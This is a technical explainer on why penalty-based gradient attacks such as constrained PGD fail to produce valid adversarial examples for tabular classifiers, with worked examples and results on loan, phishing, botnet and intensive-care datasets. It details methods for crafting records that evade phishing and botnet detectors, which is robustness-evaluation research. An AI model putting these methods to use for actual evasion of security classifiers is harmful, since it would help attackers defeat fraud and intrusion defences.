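# Why penalty terms fail to keep gradient attacks on tabular models within feature constraints

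## What a valid attack on tabular data must satisfy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model mislabel a photograph. Developers now produce adversarial examples to test their own models, running the strongest attack they have and measuring how often the model still answers correctly.

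Banks, hospitals and network operators often use tabular models, which take rows of a table as input. Each row is a record, such as a loan or a patient, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it. An attack on a tabular model must change the model's answer and leave a row that could exist. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) proposes constrained projected gradient descent (constrained PGD), which uses gradients to try to do both. It maximises the model's loss, a measure of its error, minus a penalty for each rule that the altered row breaks. It rarely does both. On the paper's loan data, it produced a possible loan that the model misjudged in 9.85% of cases, and on the botnet data it never succeeded. To weigh the explanations for this, we first need to define a possible row and a successful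 attack.

### Why images are easier

A greyscale photograph is stored as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) points out that any list of numbers in that range is a valid image. An attacker can therefore change one pixel without regard to the others, and if a value reaches 258, clipping it to 255 makes the image valid again. The perturbation budget, epsilon, limits how far the altered input may be from the original. If the budget is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two.

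Table rows allow much less freedom. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) gives an example with four features that hold shares of a total, such as the shares of network connections that ended with each result code. The values 0.20, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 add up to 1. If an attack raises the first to 0.50 and the last to 0.40, each value is still plausible on its own, but the total is 1.36, which no traffic could produce.

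Chernikova and Oprea also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient method that its inventors designed for images, against a classifier of malicious internet domains. At a distance of 20 from the original records the attack succeeded 98% of the time. One of the altered rows described a domain that a single IP address had contacted, with 233.56 connections in total and an average of 59.94 connections per address. With only one address, the total and the average have to be equal. The smallest, average and largest ratios of received to sent bytes should have coincided too, and came out as 119.12, 204.01 and 240.02. (Nobody can open 0.56 of a connection either, though the corrected row that they print beside it keeps the fraction.)

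Some of these rules come from the world the table describes. For example, a TCP packet, which carries internet traffic, holds at most 1,500 bytes. Other rules come from feature engineering, where analysts compute columns from raw data. If a table contains the minimum, average and maximum of the same quantity, the average must lie between the other two.

### Four kinds of constraint

A feature constraint is a rule that every real record obeys. A record is valid if it satisfies all of them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the constraints into four kinds:

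- Immutability: the attacker cannot change the feature. In the loan data, 19 features are under the lender's control, and a borrower has no way to touch them.
- Range: the feature stays between a lower and an upper bound. A loan amount cannot be negative.
- Type: the feature takes only values of a certain sort, such as whole numbers or one category out of a fixed list. A count of connections is a whole number.
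- Relation between features: the value of one feature limits the value of another. A customer's average transaction over ten days cannot exceed the largest transaction in the same ten days.

Most models take only numbers, so categories are usually one-hot encoded, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. A valid attack must preserve this pattern. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJumpAttack, an attack for images, left values as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns when run without constraints on records of network flows.

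Some of the four kinds of constraint are harder to satisfy than others. An attacker can satisfy immutability by leaving the column unchanged, and a range by clipping. Types require rounding, which changes the record again after the attack has chosen its values. Relations are harder, because changing one feature may require changing a second by an exact amount, and the second may itself depend on a third. Researchers have attended to relations least consistently. Of the 53 tabular attack studies covered by the literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 33 account for mutability and 38 for structural constraints, but only 13 handle both together with relations between features.

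Simonetto and colleagues wrote a small formal language in 2021 to state such rules in a uniform way. A simple constraint in this language either compares two expressions, built from features and constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, or requires a value to belong to a finite list. "And" and "or" join simple constraints into larger ones. An expression may also refer to a feature's value in the original record. This is useful for the botnet data, where an attacker can open extra connections but cannot undo the ones already made, so the new count must be at least the old one.

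Validity in this sense depends on a written list of rules. If the list is incomplete, an impossible record can pass every check. The list can also be too strict. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the training set, so a loan slightly larger than any in that set counts as invalid even though a bank could grant it. Some researchers avoid this problem by altering the real object, such as a malware file, and then computing its features. These attacks produce possible objects by construction, but each new domain needs its own list of permitted alterations.

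### Projected gradient descent

Constrained PGD extends projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes a record to increase the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for that record gets worse. PGD keeps the model fixed, whereas training adjusts the model to lower the loss. Despite its name, PGD therefore performs gradient ascent. The attacker needs the model's parameters because PGD computes derivatives through the model. PGD starts from the original record and repeats three operations.

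1. Gradient. The attacker computes, for each feature that the attack may change, how fast the loss rises when that feature rises slightly.
2. Step. Each of these features moves by a fixed amount, the step size alpha, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
3. Projection. If the record now lies further from the original than epsilon, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the budget.

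In symbols, with x(t) for the record after t rounds, y for its correct label and Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ loss(x(t), y) ) )

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a feature that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) use the gradient itself in the update, while *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses its sign.

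Suppose a record has two features, the share of connections that succeeded (0.40) and the share that failed (0.60). The gradient is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the step size is 0.05 and the budget is 0.06. Both features rise by 0.05, to 0.45 and 0.65. The record is now about 0.071 from the original in straight-line distance, which exceeds the budget, so the projection shrinks both changes to about 0.042 and leaves the record at 0.442 and 0.642. The loss has probably gone up. The two shares now add up to 1.08 instead of 1, and none of the three operations prevents this because none of them refers to the sum.

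Distances between rows only make sense if the columns share a scale, so Simonetto and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. They measure the change to a row by the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, and cap it at a value called epsilon. In 2021 they set epsilon to 0.2 for loans and 4 for botnet traffic, where the largest possible distances between rescaled rows are about 6.9 and 27.5. In 2024 they used 0.5 for every dataset. Image researchers cap the change so that a person will see no difference, a reason that applies only loosely to tables. A bank clerk may check suspicious applications by hand, but Simonetto and colleagues concede that nobody had compared the proposed measures of a noticeable change with human judgement.

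### Counting successes

Three rates measure the results of an attack on a set of records. The constraint rate is the share of records for which the attack produces a valid altered record. The misclassification rate is the share for which it produces an altered record that the model misclassifies, valid or not. The joint rate is the share for which it produces an altered record that is both valid and misclassified, and only this rate measures real success.

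Suppose an attacker starts with 100 records that the model classifies correctly. After the attack, the model misclassifies 90 of them, and 10 of the altered records are valid. The joint rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. It is 0 if the 10 valid records are the same 10 that the model still classifies correctly, which is plausible because a record the attack has hardly moved is likely to keep both its validity and its label. A second attack causes only 30 misclassifications, but 60 of the altered records are valid and 20 are both misclassified and valid, so its joint rate is 20%. The first attack's misclassification rate is three times as high, yet its joint rate could be 0. Similar results occur in practice. On the botnet network of 2021, plain PGD had a misclassification rate of 100% and a constraint rate of 0%.

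Studies from 2024 onwards mostly report robust accuracy, the share of records that the model classifies correctly under attack, with every invalid result counted as a failed attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. In the invented case, robust accuracy is 100% after the first attack and 80% after the second. Simonetto and colleagues don't attack records that the model already misclassifies, but they count them as errors. An attack that never succeeds therefore leaves robust accuracy equal to the model's accuracy on unaltered records (its clean accuracy), which is between 66.4% and 97.8% in their tests. Their 2021 rates cover only records that the model originally classified correctly, so a joint rate of 10% on a model with 70% clean accuracy corresponds to a 7-point drop in robust accuracy.

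Ignoring validity can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. It looks weaker when evaluators count impossible records as successes, and stronger when they run an image attack and then throw the impossible records away, because almost no records are left. *TabularBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences for tabular models, reports that disregarding the constraints overestimates robustness and leads developers to pick worse architectures and defences. Simonetto found that, for models with ordinary training, robustness against unconstrained attacks is unrelated to robustness against constrained ones.

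Equality constraints are hard to check exactly because a computed ratio will rarely match its column to the last digit. The software that accompanies TabularBench lets the user set a tolerance for equalities. The constraint rate on a dataset with many equalities therefore depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

### The four datasets

Most of the evidence on constrained PGD comes from four datasets. The relation counts below are from Simonetto et al. (2021 for the first three rows, 2024 for the last).

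| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | whether a borrower will repay a loan | 1,220,092 | 47 or 28 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) |
| URL | whether a web address is a phishing link | 11,430 | 63 | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) |
| CTU-13 | whether network traffic comes from a botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 (326 linear, 34 non-linear) |
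| WiDS | whether an intensive-care patient will survive | 91,713 | 186 | 30 (all linear) |

A linear relation only adds features or multiplies them by fixed numbers. In the phishing data, for example, the hostname can be no longer than the whole address. One non-linear relation in LCLD, a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club, is the formula that ties the monthly instalment to the amount, the interest rate and the term. This difference matters to a gradient method because a linear expression has the same slope everywhere, while the slope of a ratio or a power changes from record to record. The phishing data also has if-then rules of the form "if the address contains http, it contains a slash".

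In each dataset the attacker starts from the class that someone has a motive to disguise, or that would do the most harm if missed: bad loans, phishing links, botnet traffic, or patients who will die. These classes can be tiny, as in CTU-13, where botnet traffic makes up 0.7% of the data.

The published descriptions of these datasets disagree. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues give LCLD 28 features in a table and 47 in the accompanying text. The larger number fits the earlier paper, which lists 94 range conditions, two for each feature. The smaller number may count the columns before one-hot encoding, which splits a categorical feature into several columns, though Simonetto and colleagues do not say so. In his thesis, Simonetto lists nine LCLD relations, not ten. One of them, that the loan term is either 36 or 60 months, could equally count as a type constraint. He gives WiDS 30 relations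 in one place and 31 in another.

The disagreement over CTU-13 affects the explanation of the attack's failures. The 2021 paper has 34 non-linear relations, while the 2024 paper treats all 360 as linear. The same rule may appear in a different form in each paper. For example, "bytes divided by packets is at most 1,500" is non-linear because of the division, but multiplying both sides by the number of packets gives a linear rule that the same records satisfy. The 2024 paper also describes all 14 phishing relations as linear in its main text, but its appendix keeps the split of seven linear and seven non-linear.

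### A search that needs no gradients

When a gradient attack finds no valid adversarial example, either none exists within the budget or the attack has missed it. MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, helps to tell which, and it needs only the probabilities the model returns. It tries to minimise three numbers: the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original record, and the sum of the same penalties that constrained PGD uses. The search begins with many copies of the original record, because the original is valid and its neighbours are easier to keep valid than random starting points. In each generation, the program picks parents, combines stretches of their feature values into offspring, and randomly alters some of the features that an attacker may change, within their ranges. It then compares parents and offspring,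 and one candidate beats another if it is no worse on any of the three numbers and better on at least one. The program keeps the candidates that no other beats and fills the rest of the population with the next best. Because the three numbers stay separate, nobody has to choose how to weight misclassification against constraint violation.

A successful MoEvA2 search proves that a valid adversarial example exists for that record. On the 2021 neural networks, MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loan records and all the botnet records, so a lack of valid examples cannot explain constrained PGD's poor results there. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because a longer one may succeed. On one of the 2024 botnet models, robust accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0% when Simonetto and colleagues raised the search from 100 generations to 1,000. The search is also slow, taking 75 seconds against one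 of the phishing models, compared with one second for their improved gradient attack.

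## How constrained PGD turns constraints into penalties

The simplest way to get valid records from PGD is to correct its output afterwards. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked each record with plain PGD, then used Gurobi, an optimisation solver, to look for a nearby record that satisfied every constraint and stayed within the budget. The solver found one for 2.43% of the loans and for all of the botnet records, but the neural networks classified every corrected record correctly, so the joint rate was 0 on both datasets. The solver's search did not take the classifier into account, and the corrections undid whatever had caused the errors.

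Constrained PGD deals with the constraints during the attack instead, by translating each one into a penalty that every gradient step takes into account.

### A language for constraints

The translation needs constraints in a standard form, and the formal language of 2021 supplies it. The language has two levels, constraints (ω) and the numerical expressions inside them (ψ):

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

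ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Vertical bars separate the permitted forms. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ⪰ stands for any of the comparisons <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, and ⊕ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The letter c stands for a constant, f for a feature, and xᵢ for the i-th feature's value in the original record. The constraint f = xᵢ makes a feature immutable, and a range is two comparisons joined by "and".

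The constraint language has no exponentiation operator, but the loan instalment formula raises a number to the power of the loan term. Using only the language as defined, the user would have to write out 36 or 60 multiplications. The TabularBench software accepts additional operators.

### The translation table

A penalty function takes a record and returns zero if the constraint holds, or a number that grows with the violation. Each form in the constraint language has its own penalty. The examples below use a loan applicant with 12 open accounts but only 10 in total, and a 40-month loan term from a lender that offers only 36 or 60 months.

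| Constraint | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) | 12 ≤ 10 gives 2 |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) | 10 < 10 gives τ |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | absolute value of ψ₁ − ψ₂ | 12 = 10 gives 2 |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | smallest absolute value of f − ψᵢ | 40 ∈ {36, 60} gives 4 |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | sum of the two penalties | 2 and 4 give 6 |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | minimum of the two penalties | 2 and 4 give 2 |

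The tiny positive number τ keeps the penalty for a strict inequality above zero when the two sides are equal, since equality violates the constraint. The sum works for "and" because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero, and the minimum works for "or" because it is zero when either number is zero. The table has no rows for ≥ and >, which become ≤ and < when the sides are swapped, or for ≠, which a user can write as "less than, or greater than".

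The 2021 version of the table omits the absolute value from the row for lists of allowed values, which must be a misprint. If the allowed loan terms are 36 and 60 months, a 48-month term gives differences of 12 and −12, and the penalty is the smaller, −12. The 2021 definition counts a constraint as satisfied when its penalty is zero or less, so the 48-month loan would pass. The attack would also gain by shortening the term, because subtracting a negative penalty raises the objective. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) prints the row with the absolute value and requires the penalty to equal zero. The TabularBench documentation is consistent with this version. It writes a list of permitted loan terms as equalities joined by "or", which the table turns into a minimum of absolute differences.

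The slopes of these functions give the direction in which the attack should change each feature to repair a record. For the applicant above, reducing the number of open accounts, raising the total or shortening the term lowers the penalties. If the term were 50 months, the nearest permitted value would be 60, and lengthening the term would lower the penalty. A minimum has the slope of only its smallest member, so it gives the attack no information about the other options.

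### The objective and the update

Constrained PGD looks for the change δ, no larger than epsilon, that maximises

loss(x + δ, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

where the sum runs over the constraints. No coefficient stands in front of any penalty, so every penalty weight is 1. When Simonetto and colleagues restated the attack in 2024, they kept the sum unweighted. The update is the PGD step from before with two additions, the penalty gradients and a repair function R:

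x(t+1) = Π( R( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ loss − Σᵢ ∇ penalty(ωᵢ) ) ) )

Immutable features need no penalty, because the attack never moves them.

### Constraints that drop out of the loss

In the 2021 method, Simonetto and colleagues include only convex penalties in this sum, because they consider the full problem intractable, and leave the other constraints to R. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so a convex penalty cannot have separate valleys. The penalty for the loan term is not convex. It is zero at 36 months, rises to 12 at 48 and returns to zero at 60. An attack that starts from a 36-month loan would have to pass through these higher penalties to reach the other permitted value.

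Penalties for linear constraints are convex. In practice the restriction would remove:

- rules containing "or", which include every if-then rule in the phishing data;
- lists of allowed values, such as the loan term;
- equalities with products, ratios or powers, such as the instalment formula;
- most inequalities with products or ratios, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet when the rule divides bytes by packets.

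Based on the published counts, about 7 of the 14 phishing relations, 7 of the 10 loan relations and 34 of the 360 botnet relations would drop out of the loss, while all 30 relations in the intensive-care data would remain.

The experiments probably did not follow this rule. In the introduction to the same work, Simonetto and colleagues say that differentiable constraints go into the loss and non-differentiable ones are handled by a later correction. This differs from a convexity criterion, since a product of two features is differentiable but usually not convex, while an absolute difference is convex but has no derivative at zero. They also attribute the failure on the botnet data to its 360 constraints, each of which adds a term to the function. That count includes the 34 constraints that the rule would exclude, unless they had multiplied out the ratios beforehand. The 2024 formula also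 sums over all constraints, with no mention of a convex subset.

Allowing only convex penalties would do more harm than good. PGD needs only a gradient, and a minimum or a ratio has one almost everywhere. The classifier's loss has many local maxima and minima, so the maximisation would be hard even with convex penalties. Dropping the instalment formula from the loss would also leave the attack with no information about that constraint until the repair.

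### Repair

Repair is easiest for an equality with a single feature on one side, because a program can compute the other side and overwrite the feature. In TabularBench's example, the first column must equal the sum of the other two, so the row (0, 1, 2) becomes (3, 1, 2). An "or" between two inequalities doesn't determine a single value to write in, and Simonetto and colleagues do not explain how R should handle that case.

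The order of repair and projection also matters. The 2021 update repairs the record first and then projects it back into the budget. With an L2 budget, the projection moves the record along a straight line towards the original. If two records satisfy a linear constraint, so does every point on the line between them, so the projection can't break it. R handles the constraints that lack this property. For example, a total must equal an average times a count, and the original record has a total of 0.2, an average of 0.5 and a count of 0.4. A step raises the average to 0.7 and the count to 0.6, and the repair sets the total to 0.42. If the budget is 0.2, the projection scales the changes down and leaves an average of 0.612, a count of 0.512 and a total of 0.323. The average times the count is now 0.313, so the projection has broken the constraint that R had just repaired.

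The 2024 version repairs the equality last, so the equality holds, but overwriting a feature may push the record outside the budget. CAPGD, the successor to constrained PGD, has options in TabularBench that suggest its developers had both broken equalities and budget violations in mind. By default, it repairs equalities after every step and again at the end, and it has a setting for a margin on epsilon, which defaults to 0.05.

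### Rounding

A valid record has to satisfy the constraints after rounding. The table could express a whole-number requirement as membership in a long list of integers. That penalty would rise and fall between each pair of neighbouring integers, so the convex restriction would exclude it and R would have to do the rounding. The 2021 description gives no rule for this.

A whole-number feature can naturally be rounded either to the nearest whole number or towards its original value. If the original count is 3 and the attack has raised it to 4.6, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 5, which moves the record further from the original and perhaps over the budget. Rounding towards the original gives 4 and always stays within the budget, but it undoes part of the change meant to fool the classifier. Both rules preserve comparisons between two whole-number features, such as open accounts and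 total accounts, but they can break constraints on sums. The values 2.6, 2.6 and 5.3 satisfy a + b ≤ c, but their nearest whole numbers, 3, 3 and 5, do not. Equalities are affected most. If 11.4 connections over 4 addresses give an average of 2.85, rounding the connections to 11 makes the correct average 2.75, so a program must recompute the average after rounding.

One-hot columns need to be rounded as a group. Rounding 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 separately gives 1, 1 and 0, which puts the record in two categories. Setting the largest value to 1 and the others to 0 always gives a valid encoding.

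Small budgets can also rule out any valid change to such features. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching a feature between its two permitted values moves the input a distance of 1, and moving a one-hot feature to another category moves it √2, about 1.41. Both distances exceed the loan budgets of 0.2 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.2, a 36-month loan can reach 40.8 months at most, and the only valid value in that range is the original 36. If the classifier changed its answer partly because of those 4.8 months, rounding back to 36 removes that part of the effect.

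### How large a weight has to be

Even if every constraint had a smooth penalty and no feature needed rounding, a penalty weight of 1 could still cause failure, because the attack can break a constraint to reach a higher loss. Whether this raises the penalized objective depends on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable loss would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly. Breaking the constraint by a small amount c raises the loss by about the multiplier times c and adds a penalty of the weight times c, so the objective rises when the multiplier exceeds the weight.

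Optimisation textbooks call this result the exact penalty theorem. Under the usual regularity conditions on the constraints, the best valid record in a neighbourhood also has the highest loss minus penalties if every penalty weight is larger than the size of the corresponding multiplier. If a weight is smaller than the size of its multiplier, an invalid record nearby scores higher.

In an invented example with two features, u and v, the loss is 3u − v, the budget is a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and a record is valid if u = v. The valid record with the highest loss is (0.71, 0.71), where the loss is 1.41. If u may exceed v by up to 0.1, the highest loss rises to 1.61. This increase is about twice 0.1, which matches the multiplier of 2.

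The attack maximises 3u − v − w|u − v|, where w is the penalty weight. When u > v, this equals (3 − w)u + (w − 1)v. Constrained PGD uses w = 1, which reduces the expression to 2u. The attack therefore goes to the invalid point (1, 0), which scores 2, while the best valid record scores 1.41.

| Weight w | Best point (u, v) | Violation u − v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.95, −0.32) | 1.26 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
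| 1.5 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 |
| 1.9 | (0.77, 0.63) | 0.14 |
| 2 or more | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |

The violation shrinks as the weight w grows and disappears at w = 2. More steps would not help an attack with w = 1, since they would only move it closer to the invalid point.

The exact result depends on the absolute value. A squared penalty, w(u − v)², is nearly flat when u is close to v, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. The best point then violates the constraint by about 0.19 with w = 5 and 0.01 with w = 100, and no finite weight reduces the violation to zero.

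In a real attack nobody knows the multipliers in advance, and they depend on how the user writes the constraint. Suppose the limit is 1,500 bytes per packet and a record has 160,000 bytes in 100 packets. The violation is 100 if the user writes the constraint as bytes / packets ≤ 1,500, but 10,000 if the user writes it as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets. A weight of 1 may therefore be enough for the second version and too small for the first. Units also change the size of a penalty. TabularBench compares the loan term with 36 and 60, so one unit of that penalty is a month, while for a dollar amount in the same list it would be a dollar.

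The multipliers also change during the attack. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, the slope of the loss is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose 3u − v is now the change in the model's log-odds for the wrong class. When the correct class has a probability of 99%, the slopes of the loss are 0.03 and −0.01, and a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 100 in the example. Once that probability has fallen to 10%, the slopes are 2.7 and −0.9, and the same weight acts like 1.1, which is below the threshold. A fixed weight can therefore be much too large at the start of the attack and too small at the end, which is a reason to adjust the weights as the attack runs.

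In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes of constrained PGD's weakness, none of which was the penalty weights: its step sizes follow a fixed schedule, it does not take into account whether the loss is still improving, it does not check validity between steps, and it always starts from the original record.

### What a large weight costs

The theorem suggests setting the weight very high. It describes where the best point lies, however, and says nothing about how quickly a gradient attack gets there. In the example with w = 5, the gradient is (−2, 4) wherever u is above v and (8, −6) wherever u is below v. Both point mainly across the line u = v and only slightly along it. Suppose each step has a length of 0.1, because the attack divides the gradient by its own length, as PGD with an L2 budget commonly does. The first steps from (0, 0) are:

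| Step | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | −0.032 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | −0.008 |
| 3 | 0.130 | −0.002 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.087 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.004 |

The record zigzags across the line. Each step changes u − v by 1.34 step lengths in one direction or 1.4 in the other, so the violation after a step can be as large as 1.4 step lengths, or 0.14 here. Along the line, the record advances 0.32 of a step length from one side and 0.14 from the other, an average of about 23% of a step length per step. The zigzag therefore takes a little over 40 steps to reach the best valid point, compared with 10 for a direct walk. The average advance is 49% of a step length with w = 3, 10% with w = 10, and about 1% with w = 100, where the zigzag takes roughly 1,000 steps.

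The update in Simonetto et al. (2021) uses the sign of the gradient, which is worse in this example. With w = 5, the first step goes to (0.1, −0.1). The gradient's signs there are minus and plus, so the second step returns to (0, 0), and the attack repeats these two steps forever. Any weight above 3 has the same effect. The 2024 form multiplies the gradient itself by the step size, so a large weight lengthens the jumps. With w = 100, u − v changes by about 200 times the step size at each step. The attacker then has to reduce the step size, which makes progress along the line slow again.

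Inequalities are easier to satisfy. If validity only requires u ≤ v, the record still zigzags, but about half of its positions are valid, and an attack that checked validity after each step could keep the best valid one. Constrained PGD doesn't check, so whether it returns a valid record depends partly on which side of the line u = v the last step ended.

Almost every point violates an equality constraint by some amount, and the final step size determines how large the remaining violation is. With w = 5, bringing the violation below 0.01 requires final steps no longer than about 0.007. Steps that short from the start would take about 600 iterations to reach the best valid point, so a practical attack starts with longer steps and shortens them. If the remaining violation exceeds the evaluator's tolerance for equalities, the record counts as invalid unless a repair replaces the feature with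 its exact value.

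## Phishing links: if-then rules and step size

The phishing data should be the easiest of the four datasets for a penalty method. It has only 14 relations between features, half of them if-then rules, and Simonetto and colleagues called it the simplest case in their 2024 study. Some features count how often strings such as "www" or "&" appear in the page's address. Others come from outside services, such as the page's rank or whether it appears in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

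Constrained PGD still fails on almost every link. The main cause is likely that constrained PGD, as Simonetto and colleagues ran it, hardly moves the record. The penalty for an if-then rule also has a weakness when the attack rounds its result, but that can't be the main cause, because CAPGD uses the same penalties and succeeds on most links against three of the five networks in the study.

### A hundred-thousandth of a slash

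Take the rule "if the address contains http, it contains a slash". Let a be the number of times "http" occurs and b the number of slashes, so that the rule reads "if a > 0, then b > 0". The constraint language has no "if", but an if-then statement is true exactly when its first half is false or its second half is true. The rule therefore becomes

a ≤ 0 or 0 < b

and the translation table turns it into

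penalty = min( max(0, a), max(0, τ − b) )

In their worked example of a strict inequality, Simonetto and colleagues set τ to 0.00001. For an address with one "http" and no slash, the two terms are 1 and 0.00001, and the penalty is the smaller one. The penalty can never exceed 0.00001, however many times "http" occurs, because the slash count b cannot fall below zero. Slash counts are whole numbers, but a gradient attack treats them as continuous until it rounds them. Before rounding, the attack can therefore satisfy the rule by raising b to just 0.00001, where the penalty becomes zero. Nothing in the objective then pushes b further towards 1.

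Rounding can break the rule even when the penalty is zero. Suppose that an address begins with no "http" (a = 0) and no slash (b = 0), and the attack ends at a = 1.4 and b = 0.3, where the penalty is zero. Rounding either towards the original values or to the nearest whole number gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the final record has an "http" without a slash.

The two rounding methods give different results when the original address has slashes. If b falls from 2 to 0.3, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 and breaks the rule, while rounding towards the original gives 1 and preserves it. Rounding towards the original can therefore break a rule only when the feature in the "then" half starts at zero. This should rarely happen with the slash rule, because a full web address begins with "http://" or "https://" and so has at least two slashes. An if-then rule about a rarer feature is more likely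 to break.

A user could avoid the problem by writing "b ≥ 1" instead of "b > 0". The constraint language allows this, and the two are equivalent for whole numbers. The penalty becomes min( max(0, a), max(0, 1 − b) ). At a = 1.4 and b = 0.3 it is 0.7, and it pushes b up until b reaches 1, a whole slash. Any record with zero penalty then still satisfies the rule after either kind of rounding.

### Minimum or product

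DL2, a system that Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019 for training neural networks to obey logical rules, also adds penalties for "and", but for "or" it multiplies them instead of taking the minimum. The product is zero when either penalty is zero, so it accepts exactly the same records as the minimum. The table compares the two, using "b ≥ 1" for the product.

| "http" count a | Slash count b | Minimum, b > 0 | Minimum, b ≥ 1 | Product, b ≥ 1 | After rounding to nearest |
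|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0, invalid |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 1 and 0, invalid |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 and 0, valid |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 and 1, valid |

Unlike the minimum, the product gives the attack a gradient in both variables. At a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the minimum has a slope only in a, so the penalty pushes the attack to remove the "http", even if adding a slash would do more to fool the classifier. The product a(1 − b) has a slope of 0.6 in a and −0.3 in b, so the attack can satisfy the rule either way.

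The product becomes too weak close to the point where both halves hold. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 its slopes are only 0.1 and −0.1, while the minimum has a slope of 1. A loss that rises by 0.2 for each unit of a would outweigh the product but not the minimum. Like the squared penalty, the product flattens out near that point, so no finite penalty weight rules out a small violation there. The product doesn't help with rounding either. If the user writes "b > 0", both the product and the minimum are zero at a = 1.4 and b = 0.3.

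### Results on five networks

Simonetto and colleagues ran no gradient attack on the phishing data in their 2021 study because they used a random forest for it. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies yes-or-no tests to the features. Its output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

Simonetto and colleagues tested an older attack, adapted to random forests, that ignores feature constraints. On 1,129 phishing links, it had a constraint rate of 84.23% and a joint rate of 8.50%. Its constraint rate was 0 on the loan and malware data. An attack that ignores the 14 relations can evidently alter a phishing link and still leave a valid record most of the time, though some of these records may have changed very little. MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, reached a joint rate of 31.89% on the same phishing forest.

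In their 2024 study, Simonetto and colleagues trained five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that lets a network give some features more influence than others. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, STG learns which features to use, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled records. The budget was 0.5 and the gradient attacks ran for 10 iterations. The table gives percentage accuracy on phishing links before and under attack.

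| Network | No attack | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 |
| RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 |

Constrained PGD lowers accuracy by less than 2 points on four networks and by 4.9 points on TabNet. CAPGD lowers it by 82.7 points on TabTransformer and 81.8 on RLN, and there it beats a search that takes more than a minute. Both gradient attacks maximise the same objective, the loss minus the sum of penalties, each with a weight of 1, on the same networks with the same budget. So on TabTransformer and RLN, an attack can find valid, misclassified links for most records by following that objective.

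LowProFool, a gradient attack for tabular models, cannot handle relations. It left all five accuracies unchanged after 20,000 iterations with a step size of 0.001, so a very long run is not enough by itself.

CAPGD also made constrained PGD redundant. Across all four datasets and five networks, Simonetto and colleagues found 132 records on which constrained PGD succeeded in at least one of five runs. CAPGD succeeded on all of them, and on another 6,597 where both constrained PGD and LowProFool failed. Their combined attack, CAA, consisted of constrained PGD, CAPGD and the evolutionary search in 2023, but the 2024 version leaves out constrained PGD.

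### Four suspected faults and their remedies

Simonetto and colleagues designed CAPGD to fix four faults they suspected in constrained PGD: it uses a fixed step schedule, doesn't track its progress, doesn't check the constraints between steps, and starts from a single point. A single mechanism addresses the first two. They adapted it from Auto-PGD, an attack that Croce and Hein published for image models in 2020.

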